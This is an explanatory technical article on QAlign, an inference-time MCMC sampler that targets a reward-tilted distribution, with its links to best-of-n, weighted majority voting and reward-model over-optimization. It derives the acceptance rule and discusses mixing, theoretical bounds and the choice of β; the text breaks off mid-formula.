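# QAlign: sampling from a reward-tilted distribution as an alternative to best-of-n

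## What QAlign is and the problem it addresses

QAlign is a method for getting better answers from a language model without changing the model. It uses extra computation on each prompt to generate many versions of an answer, which a second model scores, and the scores determine which versions go into a final vote. Gonçalo Faria and Noah A. Smith, of the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, published it in April 2025 in *Sample, Don't Search*. The "search" in the title refers to the usual way of using extra computation, generating many answers and keeping the one with the highest score. Faria and Smith argue that this goes wrong as the number of answers grows, because the scores are imperfect and a long enough search finds bad answers that score well. QAlign instead makes a sequence of random changes to an answer, forming a Markov chain whose samples approach a fixed distribution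 that favours high-scoring answers. Faria and Smith claim that more computation therefore keeps improving the result, that QAlign beats the common alternatives on benchmarks of mathematics, knowledge and instruction-following, and that it needs neither the language model's weights nor its token probabilities.

QAlign is unrelated to Q-Align, with a hyphen, which rates the quality of pictures and videos. In *Q-ALIGN*, a paper at the machine learning conference ICML, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained a multimodal model (one that takes images as well as text) to give these ratings. They divided the range of human scores into five equal bands, named them bad, poor, fair, good and excellent, and trained the model to answer with the right word. To get a numerical score, they convert the model's raw outputs for those five words into probabilities that add up to one, then use these as weights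 to average the values 1 to 5. In their worked example, "excellent" gets a probability of 0.815 and "good" 0.185, so the picture scores 4.81.

### Reward models, best-of-n and voting

The scores in QAlign come from a reward model. This is usually a language model with a new final layer that puts out a single number, r(y,x), for an answer y to a prompt x. People are poor at saying that an answer deserves a 7.3 but fairly good at saying which of two answers they like better, so the training data consists of pairs with a winner marked in each. The standard recipe, the Bradley-Terry model, sets the probability that y beats y′ at

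1 / (1 + exp(−(r(y,x) − r(y′,x)))).

If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of winning. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a lead of 2 gives it an 88% chance. Training adjusts the network so that it gives the winners in the data a high probability of winning. The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score for a prompt doesn't change the probabilities. The winners don't have to be based on human preferences. For one of their two reward models, Faria and Smith chose pairs of solutions to mathematics problems using the known correct answers.

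Best-of-n is the simplest way to use a reward model when answering a prompt. The base model (the unchanged language model) generates n independent answers, the reward model scores each, and the user gets the highest-scoring one. Majority voting returns the most common final answer among the samples, without using the reward model. In an arithmetic problem, for example, each solution counts as one vote for its final number. Weighted majority voting combines the two methods by giving each sample's vote a weight of exp(r/β), where r is the sample's reward score and β is a positive number that the user chooses.

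The three methods can each return a different answer. Suppose the base model writes six solutions. Three end in 12, each with a reward score of 0; two end in 15, each with a score of 1; and one ends in 18, with a score of 1.5. Majority voting returns 12, and best-of-n returns 18. Weighted majority voting with β = 1 returns 15, because the total weights are 3 for 12, 5.4 for 15 and 4.5 for 18. With β = 4 the weights are closer to equal and it returns 12, while with β = 0.5 the highest-scoring solution has enough weight for it to return 18. A smaller β gives the reward scores more influence relative to how often the base model produces each answer.

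Voting requires answers that can match exactly, so it doesn't work for open-ended tasks such as writing essays. For these tasks, Faria and Smith pick the sample whose wording overlaps most, on average, with that of the others.

### Over-optimization

If the reward model were perfect, best-of-n could only improve with n. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when it is imperfect. Asking people to judge the winning answer at every value of n costs too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" model and treated its scores as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used 90% of these labels to train smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then ran best-of-n against a proxy and checked the winning answer's gold score.

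As n increased, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked, and then fell. This is over-optimization, in which raising the reward model's score past some point makes the real quality worse.

Gao and colleagues also found a formula for the curve. It uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution has moved from another. To compute it, draw answers from the new distribution and average the logarithm of the ratio between their new probability and their old one. For best-of-n against the base model it comes to log n − (n−1)/n, which is 0 for a single answer, 5.9 for a thousand and 10 for sixty thousand. Write d for the square root of this divergence. The gain in gold score is then close to

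d(a − bd),

where a and b are constants fitted to each proxy. The gain peaks at d = a/2b and is back to zero at d = a/b, beyond which best-of-n does worse than taking one answer at random. They settled on the formula from runs of up to 1,000 answers and then tested it on a run of 60,000, so the good fit there was a real prediction.

The gold score falls, rather than levelling off, only if the proxy's errors are concentrated among the very highest scores. Gao and colleagues work through a simple case in which the proxy equals the gold score plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Selecting on the proxy then partly selects for noise, but the gold score still rises. Best-of-n mostly picks answers with very high proxy scores. With 64 answers, nearly half of the winners come from the top 1% of the score distribution, so a reward model can be accurate on average and still fail on the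 answers best-of-n picks.

The experiment is old for this field, and it used another reward model as the "truth". Results from 2026, scored against correct answers, are mixed. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) ran best-of-n with a small Llama model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Accuracy peaked at 79.3% and had dropped to 71.5% by n = 512. It also rose and then fell with two small reward models from 2025. On BigBench-Hard, a harder and mostly non-mathematical set, accuracy with the main reward model fell from a peak of 17.3% to 1.7%.

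In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) tested more widely and found much less of a problem. They combined 13 reward models with five tasks, using 32 answers per prompt. In 6 of the 65 combinations, all on one programming benchmark, the top-scoring eighth of answers were correct less often than the average answer. A separate test, with 256 answers to each of 500 competition mathematics problems, included the Tülu 3 reward model, the general-purpose one in Faria and Smith's experiments. With that model, accuracy peaked at n = 64 and was half a percentage point lower at 256, well within the noise.

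Over-optimization still happens with newer reward models, sometimes badly, but it depends on the task and on which language model is paired with which reward model. Not every best-of-n curve shows it, at least within the few hundred samples that are usually practical. Gui and colleagues caution that a curve still rising at the largest n tested may fall at a larger n.

More preference data helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the 2022 set-up with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and varied the number of labelled pairs from 600 to 300,000. The best gold score that best-of-n could reach grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of that number. Overcoming the problem by collecting more preferences would therefore take a lot of them, which is some reason to look at how the scores are used.

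### The tilted distribution

QAlign's answer is to stop looking for the maximum. It aims at this distribution over answers:

π(y|x) = p(y|x) · exp(r(y,x)/β) / Z(x)

Here p(y|x) is the probability that the base model writes answer y to prompt x. The factor exp(r(y,x)/β), which is also the weight in weighted majority voting, tilts the base model's distribution towards reward by raising the probability of answers with high reward scores. Dividing by Z(x), the sum of p(y|x) · exp(r(y,x)/β) over all possible answers, makes the probabilities add up to one.

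For two answers with rewards r and r′, the odds of the first against the second under π are their odds under the base model times exp((r − r′)/β). With β = 1, a reward advantage of 2 multiplies the odds by about 7; with β = 0.5, it multiplies them by about 55. An answer that the base model writes a thousand times less often than another needs a reward about 6.9β higher to be equally likely under π. A very improbable answer with a high reward can therefore still be less likely under π than an ordinary answer with a decent reward, whereas best-of-n picks the highest-reward answer in its sample however improbable it was. As β grows very large, π approaches the base model, and as β shrinks towards zero, π puts all its weight on the answers with the highest reward.

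Faria and Smith interpret the formula as Bayes' rule, in which the base model provides the prior, the reward provides the evidence that a person would like the answer, and π is the posterior.

They also call π the "optimal aligned distribution". The word has a precise meaning. Suppose you may choose any distribution q over answers, and you want a high average reward but pay a price for moving away from the base model:

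average of r under q − β · KL(q‖p).

Substituting the definition of π turns this into β log Z(x) − β · KL(q‖π). The first term does not depend on q. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two distributions are the same, so the best q is π.

That proof works for any r. If the reward model gives higher scores to long answers, π is the optimal distribution for someone who prefers long answers. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, *Sample, Don't Search* (October 2025), Faria writes that sampling from π would in principle give "perfectly aligned responses". This holds only if r captures what people want, and the original problem was that r fails to do so. The choice of β is also open, because each value gives a different π, which is optimal for a different penalty on departing from the base model.

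Z(x) is also impractical to compute. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^500 possible answers of just 100 tokens, and the sum needs a reward score for each one. This also rules out drawing exact samples from π by enumerating every answer. Weighted majority voting avoids computing Z(x) by sampling answers from the base model and dividing each answer's weight by the total weight of the sample. This method becomes exact with unlimited samples. With a limited number, it works poorly when the base model seldom writes a high-reward answer, because reweighting can't add answers that are missing from the sample.

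### Training a new model or working on one prompt

The common way to approximate π is to train a new model towards it. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) does this with reinforcement learning. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a loop in which the model in training writes answers, the reward model scores them, a KL penalty keeps the model near its starting point, and each update changes the weights by a limited amount. Direct preference optimization (DPO) pursues the same objective without a separate reward model, by training the language model directly on the preference pairs. Both methods produce one new model for all prompts.

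Faria and Smith prefer to leave the model unchanged and approximate π separately for each prompt. Their first argument is that this avoids the compute needed for training. They estimate that DPO training of the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model took about 1.75 × 10¹⁹ floating-point operations, which QAlign skips. But training happens once, while QAlign generates many samples for every prompt, so a service with heavy traffic can easily use more compute with QAlign. The argument is stronger for someone who has few prompts and for whom each answer matters a lot.

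The QAlign paper also argues that a single trained model has to do well on average and will be off for particular prompts, whereas a sampler can keep running on the given prompt. This seems right, but running longer brings the samples closer to π, the reward-tilted distribution, and how much that helps depends on how good the reward model is on that prompt.

People also differ in what they want. Training fixes one idea of a good answer in a model's weights, while QAlign users could swap in another reward model at any time. Faria and Smith do not test this; each of their two sets of experiments uses one reward model throughout.

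The last reason is that many of the strongest models have closed weights, so outsiders cannot train them by these methods. QAlign only needs the base model to continue a text from a given point, which a company's public interface could in principle allow. The paper's experiments use only open-weight models.

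## How the sampler works

### From translation to general answers

QAlign takes its sampler from QUEST, a machine translation method that Faria, Agrawal and colleagues introduced in *Quest* (2024). Automatic metrics of translation quality agree fairly well with human judgments, but, as with reward models, the highest-scoring output may simply be one whose score is too high. Faria and colleagues therefore sampled many translations, with probabilities proportional to exp(r/β), where r is the metric's score. They used two 7-billion-parameter models to translate between English and German or Russian. In six of eight settings, QUEST gave a better trade-off between quality and variety than ordinary sampling, as measured by a different metric from the one that guided the sampler.

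Earlier MCMC methods for text mostly changed one word or token at a time. Faria and colleagues compared this with cutting a translation at a random point and letting the model write a new ending. On one test sentence, changing a single token almost always lowered the score, while writing a new ending raised it about half the time. The second method is called the suffix proposal, and QAlign uses it unchanged.

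QAlign replaces QUEST's translation metric with a reward model trained on preferences, and it returns one final answer instead of a set. It also samples from the tilted distribution, which includes the base model's probability p(y|x). QUEST's main target leaves out p(y|x), so two translations with equal scores are equally likely, even if the base model gives one of them a much lower probability. The tilted distribution appears in the QUEST paper only as a variant, which gave similar quality and slightly less variety in a small comparison on English and Russian.

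### One step of the chain

The chain starts from an ordinary answer from the base model. Each step picks a position in the current answer, with every position equally likely, and keeps the text before it. The base model writes a new ending from there, and the reward model scores the whole new answer. The sampler then accepts the new answer with a probability that depends on the scores and lengths of both answers. If accepted, the new answer replaces the current one; otherwise the current one stays.

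The acceptance probability comes from the Metropolis-Hastings rule. The aim is that, once answers occur with the frequencies given by π, the chain moves from any answer A to any answer B as often as from B to A. The traffic then balances and the frequencies stay as they are. Metropolis-Hastings achieves this by accepting a proposal with probability

min{1, [π(new) · q(old|new)] / [π(old) · q(new|old)]},

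where q(new|old) is the probability of proposing the new answer from the old one. For the tilted distribution, the ratio of the two target probabilities is

π(new)/π(old) = exp((r_new − r_old)/β) · p(new)/p(old).

Z(x) was in both the numerator and the denominator, so it has cancelled, and nobody has to compute that sum over all possible answers. The two answers also share the text before the cut. The probability of this shared opening cancels as well, which reduces p(new)/p(old) to

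p(new ending | opening) / p(old ending | opening).

To propose the new answer, the sampler must pick this position, which has probability 1/|old| in an answer of |old| tokens, and the base model must then write the new ending. To go back, the sampler must pick the same position in the new answer, with probability 1/|new|, and the base model must write the old ending. This gives

q(old|new)/q(new|old) = (|old|/|new|) · p(old ending | opening) / p(new ending | opening).

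When the two ratios are multiplied, the probabilities of the endings cancel, and the acceptance probability is

min{1, exp((r_new − r_old)/β) · |old|/|new|}.

The base model still matters because it writes the proposals, so likely endings are proposed more often. The length ratio corrects for the choice of position, since each position is less likely to be chosen in a longer answer. Without this correction, an answer twice as long as another would appear twice as often, relative to the shorter one, as it should under π.

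Suppose β = 0.5, the current answer has 200 tokens and a reward of 1.0, and the proposed answer has 160 tokens and a reward of 0.6. The reward factor is exp(−0.4/0.5), or about 0.45, and the length factor is 200/160 = 1.25. The chain accepts the lower-scoring answer with probability equal to their product, about 0.56. For the reverse move, the product is about 1.78, so the chain always accepts. If the proposed answer's reward were instead 2 points below the current answer's, the chain would accept it about 2% of the time.

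*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) derives the same rule, with the same length ratio, for a different problem, estimating how often a model produces very unusual text. It uses the same kind of chain, which physicists call transition path sampling. The QUEST paper misprints the rule with "max" in place of "min", which would make the chain accept everything.

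The cancellation works only if the model that generates the endings is also the model in the target distribution. Faria and Smith mention prompting a model to revise its own answer as a more ambitious proposal. The sampler would need token probabilities from both the revising model and the base model. They also cite evidence that models are poor at finding their own mistakes.

### Counting rejected steps

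When the sampler rejects a proposal, it must record the current answer again as another sample. Suppose the base model writes two answers of equal length, A and B, equally often, and the rewards make A nine times as likely as B under π. For simplicity, every proposal here rewrites the whole answer. The chain accepts every proposal from B, but accepts a proposed move from A to B only one time in nine. Recording the current answer after every step makes A 90% of the samples, which matches π, whereas recording only accepted proposals makes it 83%.

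In general, leaving out rejections multiplies each answer's frequency by the share of proposals the chain accepts while at that answer. That share tends to be lowest for high-reward answers, so the samples favour them less than π does. The effect could be substantial in QAlign, where Faria and Smith set β so that the chain rejects about half its proposals.

The papers are inconsistent about whether to count the old answer again after a rejection. Faria and Smith state that the chain stays at the old answer, and their formula for the final choice averages over all steps, which is correct. But they also write that the procedure "returns the set of accepted samples". The text of the QUEST paper also says that the chain stays at the old answer, but the pseudocode adds to its list only after an acceptance, so it drops the repeats. Dorman and colleagues record the state after every step. Faria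 and Smith's published QAlign code relies on the QUEST software library, and its instructions don't specify how to count rejections. A reimplementation should record the state after every step.

### Choosing the final answer

When answers can match exactly, QAlign takes an unweighted majority vote over the chain's samples. The reward already affects which answers the chain visits, so weighting the votes by exp(r/β) would count the reward twice.

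The rule for open-ended tasks, which picks the sample most like the others, is an instance of minimum Bayes risk:

ŷ = the y in the sample that maximises (1/(T+1)) · Σ u(y, yᵗ),

where y⁰ to yᵀ are the answers in the chain and u measures similarity. If u is 1 for matching final answers and 0 otherwise, this is majority voting. For open-ended text, u is ROUGE, a score for overlap in wording. A thousand samples make about half a million pairs to compare, but each comparison is cheap next to running a language model.

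ROUGE is a crude measure for this purpose because two essays can share nearly all their words while only one keeps to a word limit. The rule finds a typical answer, and it works best when the samples' mistakes differ.

### Tokens, time and access

A uniformly chosen cut falls in the middle of the answer on average. If all answers have N tokens, the first sample requires generating N tokens and each later one about N/2, so T samples require about (T+1)N/2. Independent sampling requires TN. For 1,024 answers of 300 tokens, the chain generates about 154,000 tokens, and independent sampling about 307,000. The base model and the reward model can also reuse stored computations for the text before the cut.

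The saving in computation is smaller than it looks, because successive samples share an opening and so provide less information than the same number of independent samples.

The chain is also slower. Independent answers can all be generated at once, but each QAlign step needs the previous answer and its score. In the QUEST experiments, drawing 128 samples for each of 2,000 texts took about six hours on one GPU, compared with one hour for independent sampling. Part of the difference came from the large quality metric, which had to score every proposal. Running several chains in parallel would help, but each must first move away from its starting answer. Dorman and colleagues point out that extra chains reduce only the random error of an estimate, while longer chains also reduce its bias.

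QAlign doesn't require logits, the raw outputs from which a model's token probabilities are computed. QUEST needs token probabilities when it samples from its main target distribution, because the base model's terms don't cancel in that case.

QAlign can therefore run on a closed model only if the public interface lets the model continue from exactly the point of the cut. Asking the model in a new message to finish the text does not work, because the model would then write endings with different probabilities and the cancellation would fail. The interface must also return the model's full reasoning rather than a summary, because the chain needs the full text to cut it.

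### Mixing

The frequencies of answers in the chain approach π from any starting answer if the chain can reach every answer and doesn't move in a fixed cycle. QAlign's chain meets both conditions because a cut at the first token lets the base model write any answer it can produce. This guarantee holds only in the limit of infinitely many steps, so the frequencies may still be far from π after a thousand.

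The opening of an answer changes slowly because the sampler rarely cuts there. In a 200-token answer, a cut falls on the first token once every 200 steps on average, or about five times in a run of 1,024. Many of these proposals are rejected, because a rewrite from the start is a fresh draw from the base model and is compared with an answer already selected for reward. Faria and colleagues saw this in translation, where accepted cuts clustered near the end of the sentence, especially at small β. They also found that many accepted proposals repeated earlier samples, since the model often has only one plausible way to finish a nearly complete sentence.

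This makes the acceptance rate a poor test of mixing. Faria and Smith write that their rate of about 50% "ensures the chain mixes well", but it doesn't, because a chain that only rewrote the last few words could accept almost every proposal and never change its opening. A better test would be to start several chains from different answers and check whether they agree, but the QAlign paper doesn't report one.

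In mathematics, the opening of a solution often determines its method. Suppose two approaches to a problem lead to different final answers and both score well. *Recipes for Steering and Scaling LLMs via Sampling* (2026) warns that MCMC can get stuck in one region of such a distribution. The vote might then be nearly unanimous only because most samples share the same opening, and perhaps the same mistake.

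Dorman and colleagues took more precautions. They ran 40,000 steps per chain for each strength of tilt, using a model with only 8 million parameters that wrote 100-token passages. They discarded the first tenth of each chain, and if a standard statistic showed that the chains for a tilt still disagreed, they discarded all the samples for that tilt. They were looking for extreme outputs, so QAlign may need far fewer steps. But QAlign's largest runs have 4,096 samples per problem, and its answers are much longer and come from a much larger space of possible answers.

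### Ways to speed up the chain

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, use the suffix proposal to sample from a target that has no reward model. Their target is the base model's probability raised to a power, usually 4, which makes likely answers even more likely. They warn that the number of steps needed can grow exponentially when the chain has a poor starting point or proposals, and that long sequences make this worse.

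Their remedy is to build the answer in blocks of 192 tokens. The sampler writes the first block and runs some Metropolis-Hastings steps on it, then adds the second block and runs more steps on the two together, and so on to the end. Each stage starts from a reasonable sample for the stage before, and the sampler can revise the early tokens while the text is still short. With ten steps per block, this generated about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling on MATH500, a set of competition problems. A 7-billion-parameter mathematics model's accuracy rose from 49.6% to 74.8%, although sampling at a low temperature, which favours likely tokens, reached 69.0%. Accuracy stopped rising after about ten steps per block. This may mean that the chain had mixed well enough for the task, but it doesn't prove that the samples followed the target distribution.

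QAlign can't simply adopt Karan and Du's blocks, because its reward models score only complete answers. Karan and Du have a target for every stage because a base model can assign a probability to a partial answer. To work in blocks, QAlign would need another model to judge partial answers, or would have to finish each draft before scoring it.

Changing where the cuts fall would be easier. A later paper with the same main title, *Reasoning with Sampling* (2026), argues that uniform cuts are inefficient for Karan and Du's sampler and reduces the mixing time by choosing cut positions more carefully. The same idea would work in QAlign if the ratio of the two cut probabilities replaced the length ratio in the acceptance rule. But cutting where the model is uncertain would require token probabilities, so QAlign would lose the advantage of not needing them.

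No cut rule is best in every case. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) compares uniform cuts, cuts at weak points, and restarting from scratch every time for text that must obey a grammar. Always restarting removes the fixed opening, but the chain can no longer improve a good answer, and the method becomes a form of importance sampling. Weighted majority voting is also a form of importance sampling.

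### What theory guarantees

A standard argument gives a rough bound on how quickly QAlign's own chain approaches π. Suppose that all answers have N tokens, and let M be the largest factor by which π raises any answer's probability above its probability under the base model. On average, one step in N cuts at the first token and so proposes a new answer from scratch. These steps alone shrink the chain's distance from π by at least a fraction 1/(NM) per step on average, so about NM steps are enough to reduce the distance to 37% of its starting value. With N = 200 and M = 1,000, that is 200,000 steps. The chain may do much better because the other cuts help too, but the bound doesn't guarantee that a few thousand steps are enough.

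Zhu and Lu (2026), in *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling*, prove a lower bound on the running time of any sampler that obtains continuations from the base model and queries a reward model, which includes QAlign. Suppose the value assigned to an unfinished answer, on the scale of exp(r/β), can change by up to a factor L with each token. A sampler that gets reasonably close to the target on every such problem then needs time that grows at least as fast as L^(2N/3), where N is the answer's length in tokens. For L = 2, L^(2N/3) is about a million at 30 tokens and a trillion at 60. The proof constructs problems in which a few hidden answers hold more than half of the target's probability, and the sampler can find them only by trying one path after another.

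This is a worst case, and real prompts may be much easier. The hard problems also require exp(r/β) to vary over a range that grows exponentially with the length of the answer. If a reward model's scores stay within fixed limits at any answer length, M is also bounded, and the number of steps in the rough bound grows only linearly with length. The number of steps can still be enormous when β is small.

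The encouraging theorems apply to samplers other than QAlign's. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) analyses a random walk that adds a token or erases the last one, guided by estimates of how promising each unfinished answer is. The ideal estimate is the average of exp(r/β) over the base model's possible completions. If every estimate is within a constant factor of this ideal, and the scores of complete answers are exact, the walk gets close to the tilted distribution in a number of steps that grows roughly with the square of the answer's length. The walk often stops at an unfinished answer and has to run again, so the total number of steps grows roughly with the cube of the length. Errors in the estimates slow the walk down but don't change the distribution it approaches.

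Zhu and Lu obtain similar guarantees for sequential Monte Carlo, which develops many partial answers in parallel, dropping weak ones and copying strong ones. They also prove a bound for a Metropolis-Hastings method in which the estimates guide each proposal from the first token to the last. For both methods, the estimates must be consistent from one step to the next, and their relative error must shrink in proportion to 1/N. *ETS*, a paper at ICML 2026, instead uses Monte Carlo during generation to estimate the reward's contribution to each transition, and proves a convergence rate for this procedure.

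None of these faster rates applies to QAlign, because its proposals come from the base model and use no information about which openings lead to high rewards. A user who could train a model to score unfinished answers well would have a theoretical reason to choose one of the guided samplers. QAlign is simpler because it needs only an ordinary reward model, but it has no comparable guarantee of how soon its samples will resemble π.

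## Whether a fixed target prevents over-optimization

Faria and Smith argue that QAlign can use more and more computation without over-optimizing. Their argument has four premises:

1. The reward model makes errors, and strong selection for high scores finds them.
2. Best-of-n selects more strongly as n grows.
3. QAlign fixes β in advance, so more computation only improves its approximation of one target distribution.
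4. That target distribution is itself good.

Gao and colleagues' experiments support the claim about errors, though later work shows that the damage varies by task and reward model. The claim about best-of-n follows from a short calculation, and the claim about computation holds if the chain mixes. The claim that the target is good is the weakest, because the tilted distribution is optimal only according to the reward model's scores.

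### How n sets the strength of best-of-n

Best-of-n returns an answer y if y is among the n draws and the other n − 1 have lower rewards. Ignoring ties and repeated answers, the probability of this is

n · F(r(y,x))^(n−1) · p(y|x),

where F(r) is the share of the base model's answers with a reward below r. With n = 1,024, an answer at the 99.9th percentile of reward becomes 368 times as likely as under the base model. An answer at the 99th percentile falls to less than 4% of its original probability.

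Faria and Smith approximate this by a tilted distribution whose β shrinks as n grows. They assume that each reward value belongs to one answer and that the rewards for a prompt follow a mixture of two normal distributions, which roughly fits their histograms for nine GSM8K prompts. At large n, the component with the larger spread supplies nearly all the winners. They then choose β so that the most common reward under the tilted distribution equals the most common reward of a best-of-n winner. This gives

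β*(n) = σ / [√(2 log m) − (log log m + log 4π) / (2√(2 log m))],

where σ is the standard deviation of the dominant component and m is n times that component's share of the mixture. For a single normal distribution with σ = 1, β* is about 0.62 at n = 16, 0.32 at n = 1,024 and 0.29 at n = 4,096. Best-of-n does select more strongly as n grows, but slowly.

The two distributions peak at the same reward but differ in spread. At n = 1,024, the reward of the best-of-n answer has a standard deviation of about 0.35, while rewards under the tilted distribution have a standard deviation of 1. The tilted distribution therefore puts about 16% of its probability on answers with rewards above 4.1, which best-of-1,024 returns only 2% of the time. If the reward model's worst errors are at the extremes, sampling from the tilted distribution is more likely to return answers with those errors. The equivalent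 n also depends on which property is matched. By the formula, β = 0.5 corresponds to best-of-40, but matching the KL divergence from the base model gives best-of-19.

Yang, Salamatian and colleagues proved a version of the equivalence in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024), a year before Faria and Smith described it as "not noted in past literature to our knowledge". Yang and colleagues studied a simplified model with independent tokens and let n grow exponentially with the length of the answer. In that limit, best-of-n comes close to a tilted distribution. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) extends the proof to models in which tokens depend on earlier ones.

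Two other papers from 2024 are less direct precedents. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) showed that the usual formula for best-of-n's KL divergence from the base model is an upper bound. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch showed that best-of-n has a nearly optimal win rate for its KL divergence. Faria and Smith add the explicit formula for β*(n). The formula remains an approximation because best-of-n need not resemble a tilted distribution when n is finite, as *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) points out.

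### When the target favours a bad answer

Suppose the base model gives only three answers to a prompt. A is acceptable, B is better and C is bad. Their rewards are 0, 1 and 2, so the reward model overrates C. The table shows the probability of each answer under the base model, best-of-n and the tilted distribution.

| Distribution | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 70% | 25% | 5% |
| Best-of-6 | 12% | 62% | 26% |
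| Best-of-64 | 0% | 4% | 96% |
| Tilted, β = 1 | 40% | 39% | 21% |
| Tilted, β = 0.8 | 32% | 40% | 28% |
| Tilted, β = 0.5 | 13% | 35% | 52% |

Best-of-64 nearly always returns C, because C only has to appear once among the 64 samples. At β = 1, C has 21% of the tilted distribution, and a majority vote over enough samples returns A by a narrow margin. At β = 0.5, C has 52% and wins the vote. With enough samples, the vote returns A if β is above 0.97, B if it is between 0.62 and 0.97, and C if it is below 0.62. Keeping β fixed therefore protects QAlign from over-optimization only if the value is large enough.

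Running the chain longer can then raise the average reward but make the final answer worse, as more computation can in best-of-n. Suppose for simplicity that β = 0.5, the answers have equal lengths, and every proposal rewrites the whole answer. The chain starts at C 5% of the time, but its current answer is C 35% of the time after ten steps and 51% after fifty. A vote over a few samples will usually return A or B, while a vote over thousands will almost always return C.

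Better sampling doesn't solve this. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that their sampler gets close to a tilted distribution, as do Zhu and Lu. *Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Provable Inference-Time Alignment* (Madhow, Liang and colleagues, 2026) proves the same for a form of rejection sampling. If the tilted distribution favours C, a more accurate sampler will return C more reliably.

The tilted distribution can even be more vulnerable to over-optimization than best-of-n. Best-of-n can make an answer at most n times as likely as it was under the base model, because F is never above 1, but the exponential weight has no such limit. Suppose the base model writes a nonsensical answer once in a million tries, and that answer's reward is 10 points higher than the reward all other answers share. At β = 0.5, the tilted distribution gives the nonsensical answer a probability of 99.8%, whereas best-of-1,024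 returns it about 0.1% of the time. A QAlign chain of a few thousand steps might well never find that answer, but only because the chain had not reached its target distribution.

How much this matters depends on how often the reward model makes extreme errors. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, treat the reward as true quality plus an error. If the two are independent and light-tailed (extreme values are at least exponentially rare) and quality has no upper limit, the average quality of the tilted distribution grows without limit as β shrinks. If the error is heavy-tailed, some distributions have an enormous average reward and stay very close to the base model, yet are no better than it. The same difference between light and heavy tails appears when one keeps only answers above a high reward threshold, which is closer to best-of-n. These results therefore depend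 on the distribution of the errors rather than on tilting.

Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. The rewards of 16,000 answers from a Llama chat model looked approximately normal, and a search for token sequences with extreme rewards found only modest rewards. This makes the one-in-a-million case less worrying. But they expect real errors not to be independent of quality, as in the three-answer example, where only the bad answer has an inflated score.

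### How Faria and Smith chose β

Faria and Smith set β by the acceptance rate, not by the quality of the answers. They adjusted it on 128 samples from the GSM8K training data until the chain accepted about half its proposals, which gave β = 1 for their own mathematics reward model and β = 0.5 for the Tülu 3 reward model. They then used 0.5 on all five benchmarks in their general experiments, including those that test factual knowledge and instruction-following.

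An acceptance rate says nothing about whether the target is good, and it only loosely determines how strong the tilt is. Suppose rewards under the base model are normal with standard deviation σ, answers have equal lengths, and the rewards of an answer and its rewritten version have correlation ρ. The long-run acceptance rate is then

2Φ(−(σ/β) · √((1−ρ)/2)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. If every proposal rewrites the whole answer, ρ is 0 and a 50% rate requires β to be about 1.05σ. The tilted distribution is then about as far from the base model, in KL divergence, as best-of-3. If proposals keep much of the answer and ρ is 0.75, the same rate requires β to be about 0.52σ, which is comparable to best-of-16. Under these assumptions, both are much milder than best-of-1,024. QAlign's resistance to over-optimization could come largely from this mild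 tilt.

The effect of β also depends on the scale of the rewards. Doubling every reward would make QAlign at β = 1 behave as it previously did at β = 0.5, and its vote in the three-answer example would switch from A to C. Best-of-n would still return the same answers, because it uses only the ranking of the rewards.

A fixed β also allows more optimization on some prompts than on others. With normally distributed rewards, the tilted distribution's KL divergence from the base model is σ²/(2β²), so a prompt whose rewards are twice as spread out gets four times the divergence. One argument for this is that under the Bradley-Terry model, a reward lead of 2 is stronger evidence that a response is better than a lead of 0.1, while best-of-n treats the two alike. But a wide spread may also mean that the reward model is erratic on that prompt, in which case QAlign moves furthest from the base model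 where the rewards are least reliable.

### Using extra samples to reduce noise

A best-of-n user can also stop increasing n. In the three-answer example, they could stop at n = 6, where best-of-n is most likely to return B. Knowing when to stop is difficult, though. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) gives an example of over-optimization in which a user can't tell from the reward score alone where accuracy peaks. A user can't identify the best β from the score alone either.

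QAlign does have an advantage over best-of-n, because it can use thousands more samples to reduce random noise without selecting more strongly for reward. In best-of-n, the number of samples sets both the amount of computation and the strength of selection, so a seventh sample would turn best-of-6 into the more selective best-of-7. At β = 0.8, a single sample from the tilted distribution is B only 40% of the time, but a vote over many samples almost always returns B. Best-of-6 returns B 62% of the time.

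But the Markov chain isn't necessary for this. Weighted majority voting with the same β approaches the same result. One could also draw 6,000 answers, split them into 1,000 groups of six, and hold a vote among the highest-reward answers from each group. B would get about 62% of the votes and almost always win. The chain may still be more efficient when the base model rarely writes high-reward answers. But we can't tell from a comparison between QAlign and ordinary best-of-1,024 whether the chain, the voting or the milder selection made the difference. Faria and Smith include weighted majority voting among their baselines, but not a vote among small best-of-n groups.

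### Other ways to limit over-optimization

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, also separate computation from the strength of selection, but they choose a different target. Their analysis uses two quantities. The first, ε, is the reward model's root-mean-square error on answers from the base model. The second, C, measures how much an ideal distribution would have to raise the probability of good answers above their probability under the base model. Leaving out constants and logarithms, best-of-n falls short of the ideal by at most

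C · R/n + ε√n,

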